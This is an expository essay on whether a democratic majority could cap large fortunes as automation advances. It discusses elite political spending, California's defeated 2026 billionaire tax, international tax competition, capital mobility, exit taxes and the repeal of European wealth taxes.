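Acemoglu and Robinson use these histories to illustrate their model, not to test it. A comparison across countries gives the model some further support. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) found that inequality tends to rise after a country becomes democratic if land ownership is very unequal, which is where an established elite should be strongest. They did not find the universal fall in inequality that the median-voter theory would suggest.

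### Governments that depend on private investment

Owners can influence a government without spending anything on politics. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market democracy, because executives decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. The government cannot order them to invest, but voters blame it when jobs disappear. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment.

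Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of this argument in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found it only partly right. In their model, a tax can redistribute income without reducing investment if it falls only on what owners consume out of their profits. If the tax takes half of that consumption, an owner who invests a dollar gives up only 50 cents of consumption today, but the investment will also buy half as much later. The return on investing stays the same, so a government could in principle redistribute a great deal this way.

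The constraint returns if owners expect the tax. An owner can still consume a full dollar this year, but once the tax begins, it will take half the profits from investing that dollar. Owners then consume more and invest less before the law takes effect, so a government may lose investment just by promising a reform.

A consumption tax does not help a majority that wants to cap wealth, because it takes little from owners who reinvest. A cap has to apply to capital itself, where the government's dependence on investment is strongest.

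On the other hand, a reinvestor can't easily threaten an investment strike, because reinvesting is the one thing it wants to do. It can more credibly threaten to invest in another country. Mixed owners, who also like to consume, could still cut their investment at home. After full automation, such cuts would eliminate fewer jobs, but they would slow the growth of the revenue that pays voters' incomes.

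### Whose preferences American policy follows

The best-known attempt to measure unequal influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They recorded whether the government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes that surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They then compared the outcomes with the opinions of Americans at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of major interest groups.

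Gilens and Page found that the U.S. government adopted roughly 45 percent of the policy changes that about four in five affluent Americans favored, and about 18 percent of those that only one in five favored. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and interest groups, the opinions of middle-income Americans had almost no separate effect on policy.

Critics pointed out that the two income groups usually agree, which makes their influence hard to separate. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the method could badly underestimate the middle group's influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the original cases and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent side won 53 percent of those. Gilens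 has replied that if the public gets its way only when the affluent agree, it has "democracy by coincidence", which could end whenever their interests diverge.

After the reanalyses, it is hard to claim that middle-income voters have no influence. But neither side's figures offer much evidence about a cap. An American at the 90th percentile of income has far less than the $50 million at which Warren's wealth tax would begin, and might well vote for it. Ordinary surveys reach too few billionaires to measure their opinions separately. In *Democracy vs. Inequality* (2014), Acemoglu and Robinson thought it unlikely that American democracy was captured in the sense of their models, though they wondered whether political gridlock might have a similar effect.

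### When owners can buy AI labor

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite wins more often when it has fewer members, when they are more patient, when each has more at stake, and when each dollar buys more power. All four conditions could shift in the owners' favor as an economy approached full automation. Applying the model to AI is an inference, since Acemoglu and Robinson wrote about landowners.

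Owners would have more reason to fight a wealth tax as their fortunes grew. A 10 percent tax, the cap in the fast economy of the previous section, would cost an owner with $100 billion $10 billion a year. Defeating it would justify almost any campaign budget, far more than owners have reason to spend fighting California's billionaire tax in 2026. Reinvestors are also the most patient owners, and those who save the most would become a small group with most of the capital.

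AI labor could make each dollar spent on political influence more effective. An owner could have machines draft amendments, study every legislator's record and talk separately with each undecided voter. If a dollar bought twice as much power in the ten-owner example, the owners would win 87.5 percent of the time in a democracy instead of 75 percent, and their total spending would fall from $30 million to $25 million. If each owner's stake also doubled, they would win about 94 percent of the time and spend a total of $35 million.

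Citizens could use AI too, perhaps to organize or to track what their representatives do. In the model, though, owners spend enough to cancel any steady increase in citizens' strength, just as they cancel the bonus for votes. Citizens would gain more from AI that helped them pool small contributions, because the tiny return on each separate gift keeps them from spending. They would also gain from laws that limited how much influence money or machines could buy, if they passed them while they still won often enough. The random part of citizens' strength includes strikes and revolt, which may become less effective once owners no longer need workers or soldiers.

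The model may overstate the danger for two reasons. First, persuasion may have sharply diminishing returns, because voters have limited attention and may stop trusting messages once machines send most of them. Each further unit of power would then cost more than the last, and the owners could offset only part of the voters' advantage. Second, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that all members of the elite have the same interests. A cap with a high threshold would spare most wealthy people and weaken their largest rivals, so some of those spared might pay for the campaign to enact it.

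## California's vote on a billionaire tax in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a capital levy of 5 percent on each billionaire's net worth. The vote was 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. The tax would have fallen on about 250 people, including the founders of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Voters also approved Proposition 42, which the tax's opponents had put on the ballot to block it, and which makes any later wealth tax harder to pass.

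### The two measures

A health care workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the tax to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The union took the tax to voters, which California allows citizens to do if they collect enough signatures, because the Legislature seemed unlikely to pass it. The Legislature can raise taxes only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but no wealth tax bill since 2020 has made it out of committee, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026).

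The California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, sets out the terms. Billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026 would have had to pay the tax in 2027, or over five years at extra cost. It would have exempted real estate, pensions and most retirement accounts, and 90 percent of the money would have gone to health care. The residence date fell ten months before the vote so that owners could not avoid the tax by leaving during the campaign.

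The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected it to raise "tens of billions" over several years, and said the state might lose some income tax, less than $1 billion a year, if billionaires left.

Even the union's figure was far too small to cap billionaires' wealth. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate in *California Billionaires* that the wealth of the state's billionaires grew 31 percent in 2025. At that rate, the billionaires would have recovered the 5 percent tax in about ten weeks. The tax was still large by current standards, at about 25 times what they pay the state in income tax each year.

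Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to bar new taxes on personal property other than real estate, including shares, business interests and intellectual property. It also bans retroactive taxes except in a declared emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026), so a future tax could not easily apply to people based on where they lived on a past date. The measure led 51.3 to 48.7 percent in a late CBS News count. Only voters can repeal it, by passing another amendment, and the union has said it may try again in 2028.

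The measure also meant that Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, needed about 51.3 percent of the vote instead of a bare majority, because if both had passed, the one with more votes would have prevailed. Opponents put a third measure on the ballot, Proposition 41, which would have subjected the new revenue to a state spending limit. Nearly 55 percent of voters rejected it.

### Who paid for the campaign

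Wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million, about 11 times the $33.5 million the union's side raised, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave $102 million.

Other totals differ because they cover different dates and committees. On election night, *California billionaire tax headed for defeat* (Hwang, 2026) reported $316.7 million from billionaires and business interests, including their support for Propositions 41 and 42. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV reported more than $333 million for a single committee. The California Secretary of State (2026) listed only $11.3 million against the tax by early August, but that covered only committees formed for Proposition 40 alone. Most of the money went through Building a Better California, a committee Brin founded that worked on several measures. The committee put $229 million into Propositions 41 and 42,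 according to Paviour's *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes*.

The $378.4 million was about 0.4 percent of the $100 billion the sponsors hoped to raise, or 1.3 percent of the $30 billion critics expected. KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* puts Brin's fortune at $231 billion, so he would have owed about $11.6 billion if he still counted as a resident. In that case, his donation was financially worthwhile if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by at least 0.9 percentage points.

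In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of de facto power, citizens spend nothing because each has so little to gain. The union partly overcame this problem by pooling its members' money, but it could not match the owners' spending. Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* reports that the rival measures also forced the union to spend most of its funds early, on gathering signatures. The union then had little left to answer the advertisements that followed. Not all the owners opposed the tax. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, supported it, although it would have cost him about $10 billion of his roughly $200 billion fortune.

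### Whether the owners had already left

Opponents told voters that billionaires were leaving and that the state would lose their income taxes. The main evidence came from economists at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. They estimated that departures had removed about $540 billion, or 30 percent, of the wealth the tax was meant to reach, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion, CBS News reported.

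Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* explains an earlier version of the calculation, which arrived at $40 billion. It starts from the *Forbes* list of billionaires and removes the value of homes and three people who already lived elsewhere, chiefly Larry Ellison of Oracle. A 5 percent tax on the rest came to $94.2 billion. Removing six billionaires who had publicly left before the residence date, including Brin and his Google co-founder Larry Page, lowered the yield to $67.5 billion. Evidence from European wealth taxes suggested that nearly twice as much wealth would leave as the public announcements showed, which reduced the yield to about $40 billion. City Journal puts the loss from the six departures at a quarter of the base instead of 30 percent because it divides by a larger, uncorrected total.

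The Hoover economists also assumed that California would permanently lose the income tax paid by those who left. When they subtracted those losses, the state ended up $24.7 billion worse off on average across 100,000 simulations.

Boll and colleagues dispute that these billionaires have left California and that any departures are permanent. (Saez gave the drafters unpaid advice.) Under California law, residents who buy a house in Florida remain California residents until they cut most of their personal and business ties to California. Brin still worked in Silicon Valley at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and reportedly spent half his time in California. Of the four richest Californians, Boll and colleagues think only Page could plausibly claim to have left in time. If he and three less wealthy billionaires escaped the tax, their revenue estimate would fall from $104 billion to $89 billion.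 The disagreement about known departures is therefore largely about Brin. The rest of the gap depends on how many others left without announcing it, which nobody has observed directly.

A one-time tax on people who lived in California on a date that has already passed gives nobody a reason to leave afterwards unless they expect another tax. Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay about 0.2 percent of their wealth in state income tax each year. If a quarter of them left for good, it would take a century for the lost income tax to equal the levy. They also found that California companies' share of American start-up investment rose from 60 percent in 2025 to 82 percent in the first half of 2026. A few AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of that rise, so it is weak evidence about other start-ups.

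The critics have good evidence that owners should have expected another tax. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, a guide to the measure, points out that California adopted a "temporary" increase in its top income taxes in 2012 and extended it in 2016. Voters extended that increase indefinitely on the same day they rejected Proposition 40.

Because the tax was defeated, no court will decide who would have owed it. But the Hoover Institution guide itself observes that billionaires certain of winning a residence dispute would not have needed to spend so much to defeat the tax. They may also have been spending to prevent later taxes.

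### Did money decide the result?

Polls earlier in the year consistently showed modest support for the tax, according to Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*. Support fell as opponents filled television, phones and mailboxes with warnings that ordinary people's retirement savings would be taxed next. Hwang calls this claim largely misleading, although the measure let two-thirds of the Legislature amend any of its provisions, including the $1 billion threshold. Given the final margin, the campaign had to change the minds of only about three voters in a hundred, and $378 million could plausibly have been enough to do that.

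But the tax also had opponents who were not billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, tried to keep it off the ballot, and in June his office turned down the union's offer to cut the rate to 2 percent. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, also opposed it, along with the state's largest teachers' union, Planned Parenthood's California affiliates, and unions of firefighters and construction workers. The state Democratic Party and the main labor federation supported it. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said these divisions made the measure harder to pass than if only billionaires had opposed it.

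An earlier vote suggests that the governor's opposition mattered. In 2022, Californians voted on a tax on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric vehicles. The ride-hailing company Lyft spent millions of dollars supporting it, and Newsom opposed it. Hirneisen reports in *California voters reject tax hike on millionaires to fund EV incentives* that 59 percent voted no. The comparison is imperfect because, according to the losing campaign, thirty very rich people had spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat the tax.

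The effects of money and endorsements are hard to separate because the owners' money helped to publicize the endorsements. Billionaires provided most of the funding for Proposition 42, and most of the advertisements for it featured firefighters, police officers and construction workers. The owners' money did not guarantee a win, though. Building a Better California also put Proposition 41 on the ballot but stopped funding it in September, and the measure lost.

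John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California who studies direct democracy, summarized the research for Jefferson Public Radio before the election. He said that money does not buy votes on core issues such as abortion, but that campaigns can use it to exploit uncertainty, and that people listen more to counterarguments when their own side is divided. Both conditions held in California, where economists' estimates of the tax's yield differed by a factor of three and Democrats were openly fighting one another. Even the general idea of taxing billionaires more lacked a majority in a poll just before the election, with 45 percent of voters preferring it and 35 percent preferring to keep billionaires in the state. In the same poll, 46 percent supported Proposition 40, close to the 47.2 percent it received.

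Taxes on high incomes did better the same day. WFTV reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a graduated income tax with a rate of 8.4 percent above that level. California's indefinite extension applies to individual incomes above $371,000. Campaign spending in Washington and Colorado was tiny compared with spending on Proposition 40.

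These results fit three explanations equally well. Owners' spending may have defeated the billionaire tax, since similar ideas passed where owners spent less. Voters may accept taxes on income but distrust taxes on assets, or they may follow party leaders. One election cannot separate these explanations. Owners' spending was probably important, and may have been decisive in so close a race, but party leaders had already split over the tax.

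The income taxes that passed would also do little to restrain owners who reinvest, because they can mostly avoid these taxes by not selling stock. Boll and colleagues calculate that the four richest Californians sold so little stock between 2019 and 2025 that only 1.6 percent of their wealth gains became taxable as capital gains. In three of those years, Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Alphabet wealth. The tax that voters rejected would have applied to such owners' shares.

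### From one state to the whole country

Much of the case against Proposition 40 applied to a state acting alone. An owner can move from California to Florida and keep the same citizenship, company and customers. But the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and Boll and colleagues point out that wealthy people who renounce their citizenship owe income tax on their unsold gains. Newsom himself said he preferred a national tax on billionaires, so some Californians who voted no might support one.

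In other respects a national tax would be harder to pass. Americans cannot vote on a federal tax by ballot measure, so it would have to get through Congress, and California's experience with its own Legislature suggests that would be difficult. Lawyers also dispute whether the Constitution lets Congress tax wealth without dividing the bill among the states by population. The national electorate is less Democratic than California's, and Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, doubted that supporters would soon see such a favorable electorate again even in California.

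A national levy at the same rate would also put about four times as much of the owners' money at stake, because California's billionaires hold about a quarter of American billionaire wealth. If opponents spent the same fraction of that amount as in California, they would spend about $1.5 billion. A cap would cost the owners more still, since even the 3.5 percent yearly tax needed in the slow economy would take more in two years than Proposition 40 would have taken in total.

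## How owners and capital escape a tax by moving

The argument over California's tax was largely about where billionaires lived. But a founder who moves to Florida may leave the company's data centers in California, and a founder who stays can build the next one in Texas. Founders avoid different taxes by moving themselves than by investing elsewhere, so a majority that wants to cap fortunes has to consider what is likely to move before it decides what to tax.

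### Three kinds of movement

An owner can change *residence* to escape the taxes that a government charges its residents, typically those on personal income and wealth. Blandhol explains in *Curbing Tax Flight?* (2025) that to escape Norway's wealth tax, an owner must settle abroad, spend fewer than 61 days a year in Norway and have no home there, not even one that close relatives own. Norway can keep taxing most emigrants for three years, but under its treaty with Switzerland, people who move there are exempt from the first day. The owner's company can stay behind, and Norway still taxes its profits.

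Owners can change where their profits or wealth are reported without moving themselves or their machines. In *The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, Keen and Konrad treat this profit shifting separately from the movement of productive capital. A company could, for example, assign an AI model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay that subsidiary a high price to use the model. Growiec and colleagues suspect that owners can manipulate the price of AI software more easily than the rental price of hardware. Individuals can get a similar result by holding assets through foreign companies that their tax office doesn't know about.

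*Real investment* moves when an owner builds the next factory or data center in another country. The owner then avoids taxes on capital located in the first country, such as corporate income taxes, property taxes and a tax on robots, but not a tax on everything a resident owns worldwide. Sinn (1990) makes this point about interest income. If lenders pay tax only where they live, at the same rate on foreign and domestic interest, they have no tax reason to lend abroad.

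| What moves | Taxes it can escape | Taxes it does not escape |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's residence | Residents' income and wealth taxes | Taxes on companies, land and equipment left behind |
| Reported profits or wealth | Corporate income taxes, and personal taxes on assets the government cannot see | Taxes on land, visible equipment and sales |
| Real investment | Taxes on capital located in the country | Taxes on a resident's worldwide wealth or income |

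Trammell and Patel argue that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. That is a reason to tax owners instead of machines. But some reinvestors are firms, foundations or trusts, which have no family or home to keep them in a country.

### Why competing governments tax too little

The economist Wallace Oates suggested in 1972 that local governments would hold down taxes and spending to attract business investment, leaving all of them worse off. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski 1986) turned this idea into what became the standard model of tax competition. In the model, many identical jurisdictions share a fixed stock of capital, which moves to wherever it earns the most after tax. Each government taxes the capital within its borders to pay for public services and assumes that the others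 will not respond.

Suppose one country has $100 billion of capital and taxes it at 2 percent a year, which raises $2 billion. If it increases the rate to 2.5 percent and $10 billion of capital leaves, revenue rises by only $250 million. The owners lose almost nothing, because they can earn the usual after-tax return elsewhere. The people who stay lose about $475 million in wages and land rents, because there is less equipment to use with their labor and land. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore costs them about $1.90.

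Other countries gain the $10 billion of capital and collect $200 million a year in tax on it. The first government ignores this gain because its own residents don't receive it. If all countries had raised their rates to 2.5 percent together, owners could not have avoided the increase by moving their capital. Each country would have collected an extra $500 million, all of it paid by capital owners. Governments that act separately therefore choose lower rates than they would choose together.

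In general, a government acting alone stops raising the tax when another dollar of public services is worth

1/(1 − Tφ/K)

dollars to residents. Here T is the tax on each unit of capital, K is the capital in the jurisdiction, and φ is the amount of capital that leaves for each unit increase in the tax. In the example, this value is $1.67 at a 2 percent rate and $2.25 at 2.5 percent. Governments acting together would stop at $1.

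Wilson's *A theory of interregional tax competition* (1986) develops a similar model in which such competition occurs under some conditions but not others. His later survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, describes cases in which competition does some good, for instance by disciplining governments that do not serve their residents. *Tax and the City* notes that most theories predict lower taxes on mobile capital in small jurisdictions than in large ones, which would mean lower taxes in Norway than in the United States. However, its own model of cities and their surroundings predicts that taxes fall more in large jurisdictions as competition increases.

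Residents in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model all own the same amount of capital, so the model explains why public services are too small but has little to do with redistribution. A human-centered majority would own little capital and would gladly tax its owners. But while people still earn wages, a country acting alone cannot easily do so. Razin and Sadka likewise find that without enough coordination, taxes on capital income end up low and the burden falls on whatever cannot leave. After full automation, residents would have few wages to lose and would worry mainly about losing tax revenue.

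### The rate that raises the most revenue

Suppose the wealth that a government can tax shrinks exponentially as the tax rate τ rises, from B at a zero rate to Be^(−aτ). The number a measures responsiveness. Revenue is τBe^(−aτ), and it is greatest when

τ = 1/a.

Tax increases raise revenue only up to that rate, because beyond it they lose more from the wealth that leaves than they gain from the wealth that stays.

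*Taxing top wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2026) found a low response in Scandinavian data, where one more percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent. If taxable wealth fell by the same proportion, a would be 2 and the revenue-maximizing rate would be 50 percent. No country has tried a rate near that, so the figure mainly suggests that emigration alone would not defeat a tax of a few percent. The response would be larger if owners also hid assets. If each point then reduced taxable wealth by about 18 percent, a would be 20 and the revenue-maximizing rate would be 5 percent.

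The table applies both cases to fortunes that would total $1 trillion without a tax.

| Yearly tax rate | Taxable wealth left (a = 2) | Revenue (a = 2) | Taxable wealth left (a = 20) | Revenue (a = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (cap in the slow economy) | $932 billion | $33 billion | $497 billion | $17 billion |
| 5% | $905 billion | $45 billion | $368 billion | $18 billion |
| 10% (cap in the fast economy) | $819 billion | $82 billion | $135 billion | $14 billion |

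If owners respond strongly to the tax, raising the rate from 5 to 10 percent reduces the fortunes in the country by almost two-thirds, mainly because owners move them abroad, and also reduces revenue. Wealth would look much less concentrated in national statistics, but the owners would still have the $233 billion that left, and it could now grow untaxed. If they had moved only their residence or their paperwork, they might even still own the same data centers in the country.

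The movement of wealth abroad is a problem even at tax rates below the one that maximizes revenue. At a rate of 3.5 percent, half the wealth has already left, and a majority that wants to cap owners' fortunes has to consider how fast those fortunes are growing worldwide.

### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to lower the revenue-maximizing tax on capital if countries keep competing for it. They start by noting that owners rarely need to move existing equipment, because sending new investment elsewhere soon has much the same effect.

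In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries with the same tax rate. One country raises its rate, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. Say there is $1 billion in each country, and the investor reinvests every return. When the total reaches $3 billion, the low-tax country has $2 billion, twice as much as the high-tax country. This takes a little over eight years at a 5 percent return and about seven months at 100 percent. They give rounder figures of about a decade and one year, but after a full year at 100 percent, the low-tax country would have three times as much.

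The example assumes the old equipment hardly wears out. Trammell and Patel think equipment will lose value faster as technology advances and machines become more complex. They cite an old rule of thumb that equipment loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, compared with about 30 percent for AI chips.

In the example, capital shifts much sooner if equipment depreciates faster. Suppose equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year, and the investor earns 5 percent after paying to replace it but buys all the replacements in the low-tax country. After one year the high-tax country has $0.7 billion of capital and the low-tax country has $1.4 billion. If equipment loses 10 percent a year, it takes about two and a half years to reach the same ratio. AI chips could therefore shift between countries quickly even if returns stayed at today's levels.

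Automation could also let small tax havens attract real production, as well as profits booked there on paper. A company that builds advanced machinery today needs skilled workers nearby, and a small haven does not have enough of them. Robots could run the factory in an almost empty country. With a larger economy, the haven would be harder for other countries to sanction.

Finally, Trammell and Patel suggest that capital could operate in international waters or outer space, outside any country's jurisdiction. But a ship on the high seas is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. Owners can often choose where to register, so both places might work much like new tax havens. A tax on the owner's worldwide wealth would still cover capital there.

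### What keeps capital in place

A data center needs land, cooling, building permits and a lot of electricity. A new connection to the power grid can take years, long enough for many of the chips an owner could install to lose most of their value. An owner whose old chips wear out therefore has a good reason to put the new ones in the same building. The depreciation example probably overstates how fast AI capital could leave, at least while suitable sites are scarce.

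If hardware becomes the scarce input, as Growiec and colleagues expect, most income will come from large physical objects that officials can find. But energy can also draw capital away from countries with high taxes. According to Trammell and Patel, American companies are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there rather than the workers.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government with authority over one of these companies could refuse exports to owners who avoid a tax. But only a handful of governments have this power, and most majorities would depend on them. Their power may also weaken if owners use AI labor to develop other suppliers.

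Owners also want customers, reliable courts and protection from theft or seizure. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to require companies to contribute to a public capital fund in proportion to their domestic sales. A company could reduce its payment only by selling less in the country, not by moving its factories. This would work well against firms that sell to consumers, but less well against reinvestors who mostly sell machines to one another, since they could do without customers who have little money.

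Firms often earn more near other firms, an advantage economists call *agglomeration*. The extra profit is a *rent*, meaning income above what is needed to keep the capital where it is, and a government can tax it without driving the firm away. *Capital Mobility and Source-Based Taxation of Capital Income in Small Open Economies* lists taxing rents as one reason for even a small country to keep taxing capital within its borders. Some of the rent goes to landowners. Trammell and Patel allow that the land under future business parks could raise land tax revenue above 5 percent of income, but they expect that extra revenue to disappear if capital becomes perfectly mobile.

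A location can keep capital while taxing it at the cap only if the return after tax is at least as high as the return at the best untaxed site. In the slow economy, the reinvestor earns 7.5 percent and the cap is 3.5 percent, so moving pays if capital earns more than 4 percent in an untaxed country, about half the pre-tax return at home. In the fast economy, the return is 100 percent and the cap is 10 percent, so an owner would stay if the best untaxed site earned less than 90 percent, a tenth below the pre-tax return at home. Automation may let capital leave sooner, but if returns rise that much, even a modest advantage in power supply or security could outweigh the tax.

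### Exit taxes and taxation by citizenship

An *exit tax* is a charge on people who give up their residence or citizenship, usually on gains from assets they have not yet sold. The American version applies to citizens who renounce and long-term residents who give up permanent residence, and according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) it covers their assets worldwide. The IRS's *New contact information for requesting a deferral of the payment of tax* explains that the law treats these people as if they had sold everything they own the day before they left. They owe tax on the resulting gain above an exemption of $600,000, which rises with inflation. The IRS applies the rule to those with a net worth of at least $2 million, an average annual income tax bill above $206,000 over the previous five years, or unmet tax obligations.

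Some European rules are looser. Sweden has no immediate exit tax, according to Crowdfund Insider's *EU Looks at Exit Taxes that May Deter Wealth Migration* (2026). It taxes emigrants at 30 percent on gains from assets they acquired as residents, but only if they sell within ten years of leaving, so an owner who reinvests and never sells would pay nothing. Spain taxes unsold gains on departure and cancels the tax if the owner returns within five years without having sold. Belgium's parliament approved a capital gains tax in April 2026 that treats emigration as a sale. Deprince and Wouters (2026), in *Is the New Belgian Exit Tax for Migrating Individuals Compatible*, ask whether the tax violates the European Union's freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state.

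Little research exists on how people respond to exit taxes. Blandhol used a model of Norwegian entrepreneurs to estimate the effects of one after Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1 percent. In the model, charging owners 1 percent of their firm's market value when they leave the country reduces emigration, especially among the most productive owners, and increases the country's output. Such a small charge can have an effect because these entrepreneurs also have personal reasons to stay, and some of their firms do worse when the owner manages from a distance.

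An exit tax would be less likely to stop a patient reinvestor. Suppose a founder's shares originally cost almost nothing and the exit tax takes 20 percent of the gain, so leaving costs about a fifth of the fortune. A founder who stayed would lose the same fraction to a 3.5 percent wealth tax in a little over six years, or to a 10 percent tax in about two. An owner who plans to reinvest for fifty years would therefore pay the exit tax and leave. Leaving early would also keep the exit tax small, because it applies only to gains made before departure. If a fortune doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times larger ten years after the owner leaves, and the exit tax will not apply to any of that growth.

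A tax based on citizenship continues every year wherever the owner lives, so an owner who remains a citizen cannot escape it by moving. In Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman*, the French economist cites the American income tax, which works this way, as evidence that governments can prevent tax flight. A wealth tax based on citizenship would also apply to the owner's factories in any country, so moving them would not avoid it. The owner could still renounce citizenship, and the exit tax would then have to be large enough to replace many years of wealth tax.

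Even if no citizen escaped a citizenship tax, foreign owners could still grow richer without paying it. If an American reinvestor paid 10 percent a year in the fast economy and an equally rich foreign rival paid nothing, the rival would be twice as rich as the American after about seven years. The American majority could tax the rival only on capital in the United States, and the rival could make new investments elsewhere.

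## What happened to Europe's wealth taxes

For much of the twentieth century, European governments taxed wealth even though owners could avoid the tax by moving to a neighboring country. In 1990, twelve members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, taxed individuals' net wealth every year. By 2017 only France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland still did, and in 2018 France replaced its tax with one on real estate alone.

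Austria repealed its wealth tax in 1994, Denmark in 1997, the Netherlands in 2001, Finland, Iceland and Luxembourg in 2006, and Sweden in 2007. Germany has not collected its tax since 1997. Some countries replaced the tax with a similar one or later brought it back. The Dutch switched to a 30 percent income tax on an assumed 4 percent return on every fortune, which amounts to a 1.2 percent wealth tax. Iceland brought its tax back from 2010 to 2014 to repair its budget after the financial crisis. Spain canceled everyone's bill in 2008, restored the tax in 2011 as a temporary measure and has kept it since.

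### Why governments gave them up

When assessing the wealth tax, the German tax office valued real estate at 1964 prices and shares at current ones. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this treated owners unequally and gave the legislature until the end of 1996 to fix the law. Helmut Kohl's center-right government let the tax lapse instead, and later governments led by Social Democrats did not revive it. Outdated valuations can thus make a wealth tax illegal, but the decision not to repair this one was political.

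Sweden's center-right coalition abolished the wealth tax in January 2007, after the Social Democrats unexpectedly lost power in 2006. The coalition argued mainly that the tax drove capital abroad. Jakobsen and colleagues quote the Liberal politician Bengt Westerberg, who said that the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and Hennes & Mauritz had all moved abroad. In the years just before repeal, however, slightly more of the wealthiest people were moving to Sweden than leaving it. Famous departures in earlier decades may have influenced politicians more than current migration did. France's repeal also followed an election, which Emmanuel Macron won in 2017 after promising to narrow the tax to real estate.

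Governments could repeal wealth taxes without losing much revenue. In 2016 the four remaining taxes raised between 0.2 percent of national income in Spain and 1 percent in Switzerland, according to the OECD. Before repeal, Sweden's tax brought in about 1.2 percent of all tax revenue, but it made up roughly half of the capital taxes paid by the wealthiest 2 percent of households. Owners therefore stood to gain much more from repeal than the treasury stood to lose, an imbalance much like the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of political spending.

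The faults of wealth taxes can't be the whole explanation, because governments were cutting other taxes on the rich at the same time. The average top income tax rate in OECD countries fell from 65.7 percent in 1981 to 41.4 percent in 2008, and the average corporate rate fell from 47 percent in 1981 to 24 percent in 2017.

### How exemptions protected the largest fortunes

Household wealth grew much faster than income in these decades, so wealth taxes should have raised increasing revenue, but in most countries their revenue stayed flat or fell. Saez and Zucman (2022), in *Wealth Taxation*, argue that exemptions, avoidance and evasion had eroded the taxes well before governments repealed them. They compared what each of the last four taxes raised in 2016 with what a simple 1 percent tax on the richest 1 percent of adults would have raised if nobody had been able to avoid it.

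| Country | Top rates in law | Revenue, % of national income | Revenue from the simple tax, % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1–2.5% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| France | 0.5–1.5% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Norway | 0.85% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Switzerland | 0.2–0.5% | 1.03 | 1.36 |

Switzerland had the lowest rates and raised the most money, partly because about a quarter of its households paid. In France the richest 1 percent owned about €3 trillion. A simple 1 percent tax on the €2 trillion of that wealth above its threshold would have raised about €20 billion. The actual tax, with rates up to 1.5 percent, raised €5.1 billion.

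Much of the French gap came from an exemption for owners who managed their own companies. Among the 370 richest households, it shrank the taxable base to a tenth of their real wealth and cut the effective rate from 1.5 to about 0.15 percent. A ceiling also reduced what the richest owners owed. It limited a taxpayer's combined wealth and income taxes to 75 percent of taxable income, and these owners reported little income because they left profits inside their companies. Even without the business exemption, the ceiling would have held their effective rate to about 0.3 percent. In 2012 the government tried to count some retained profits as income when calculating the ceiling, but the Constitutional Council struck that down.

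A wealth tax with a ceiling like this is close to useless against owners who reinvest, because those who take nothing out of their companies pay the least tax even though their fortunes grow fastest.

Saez and Zucman trace the exemptions to low thresholds. The taxes reached people whose main asset was a house and who might not have had the cash to pay. They had a reasonable case for relief, and business owners used the same argument to win exemptions worth the most to the richest. Governments also let owners escape the taxes by moving abroad and mostly relied on taxpayers to report their own wealth. Until 2017 or 2018, banks in tax havens did not automatically report accounts to European tax offices. One study of leaked bank records found that the wealthiest Scandinavians evaded close to 20 percent of their taxes in 2007 through hidden offshore accounts.

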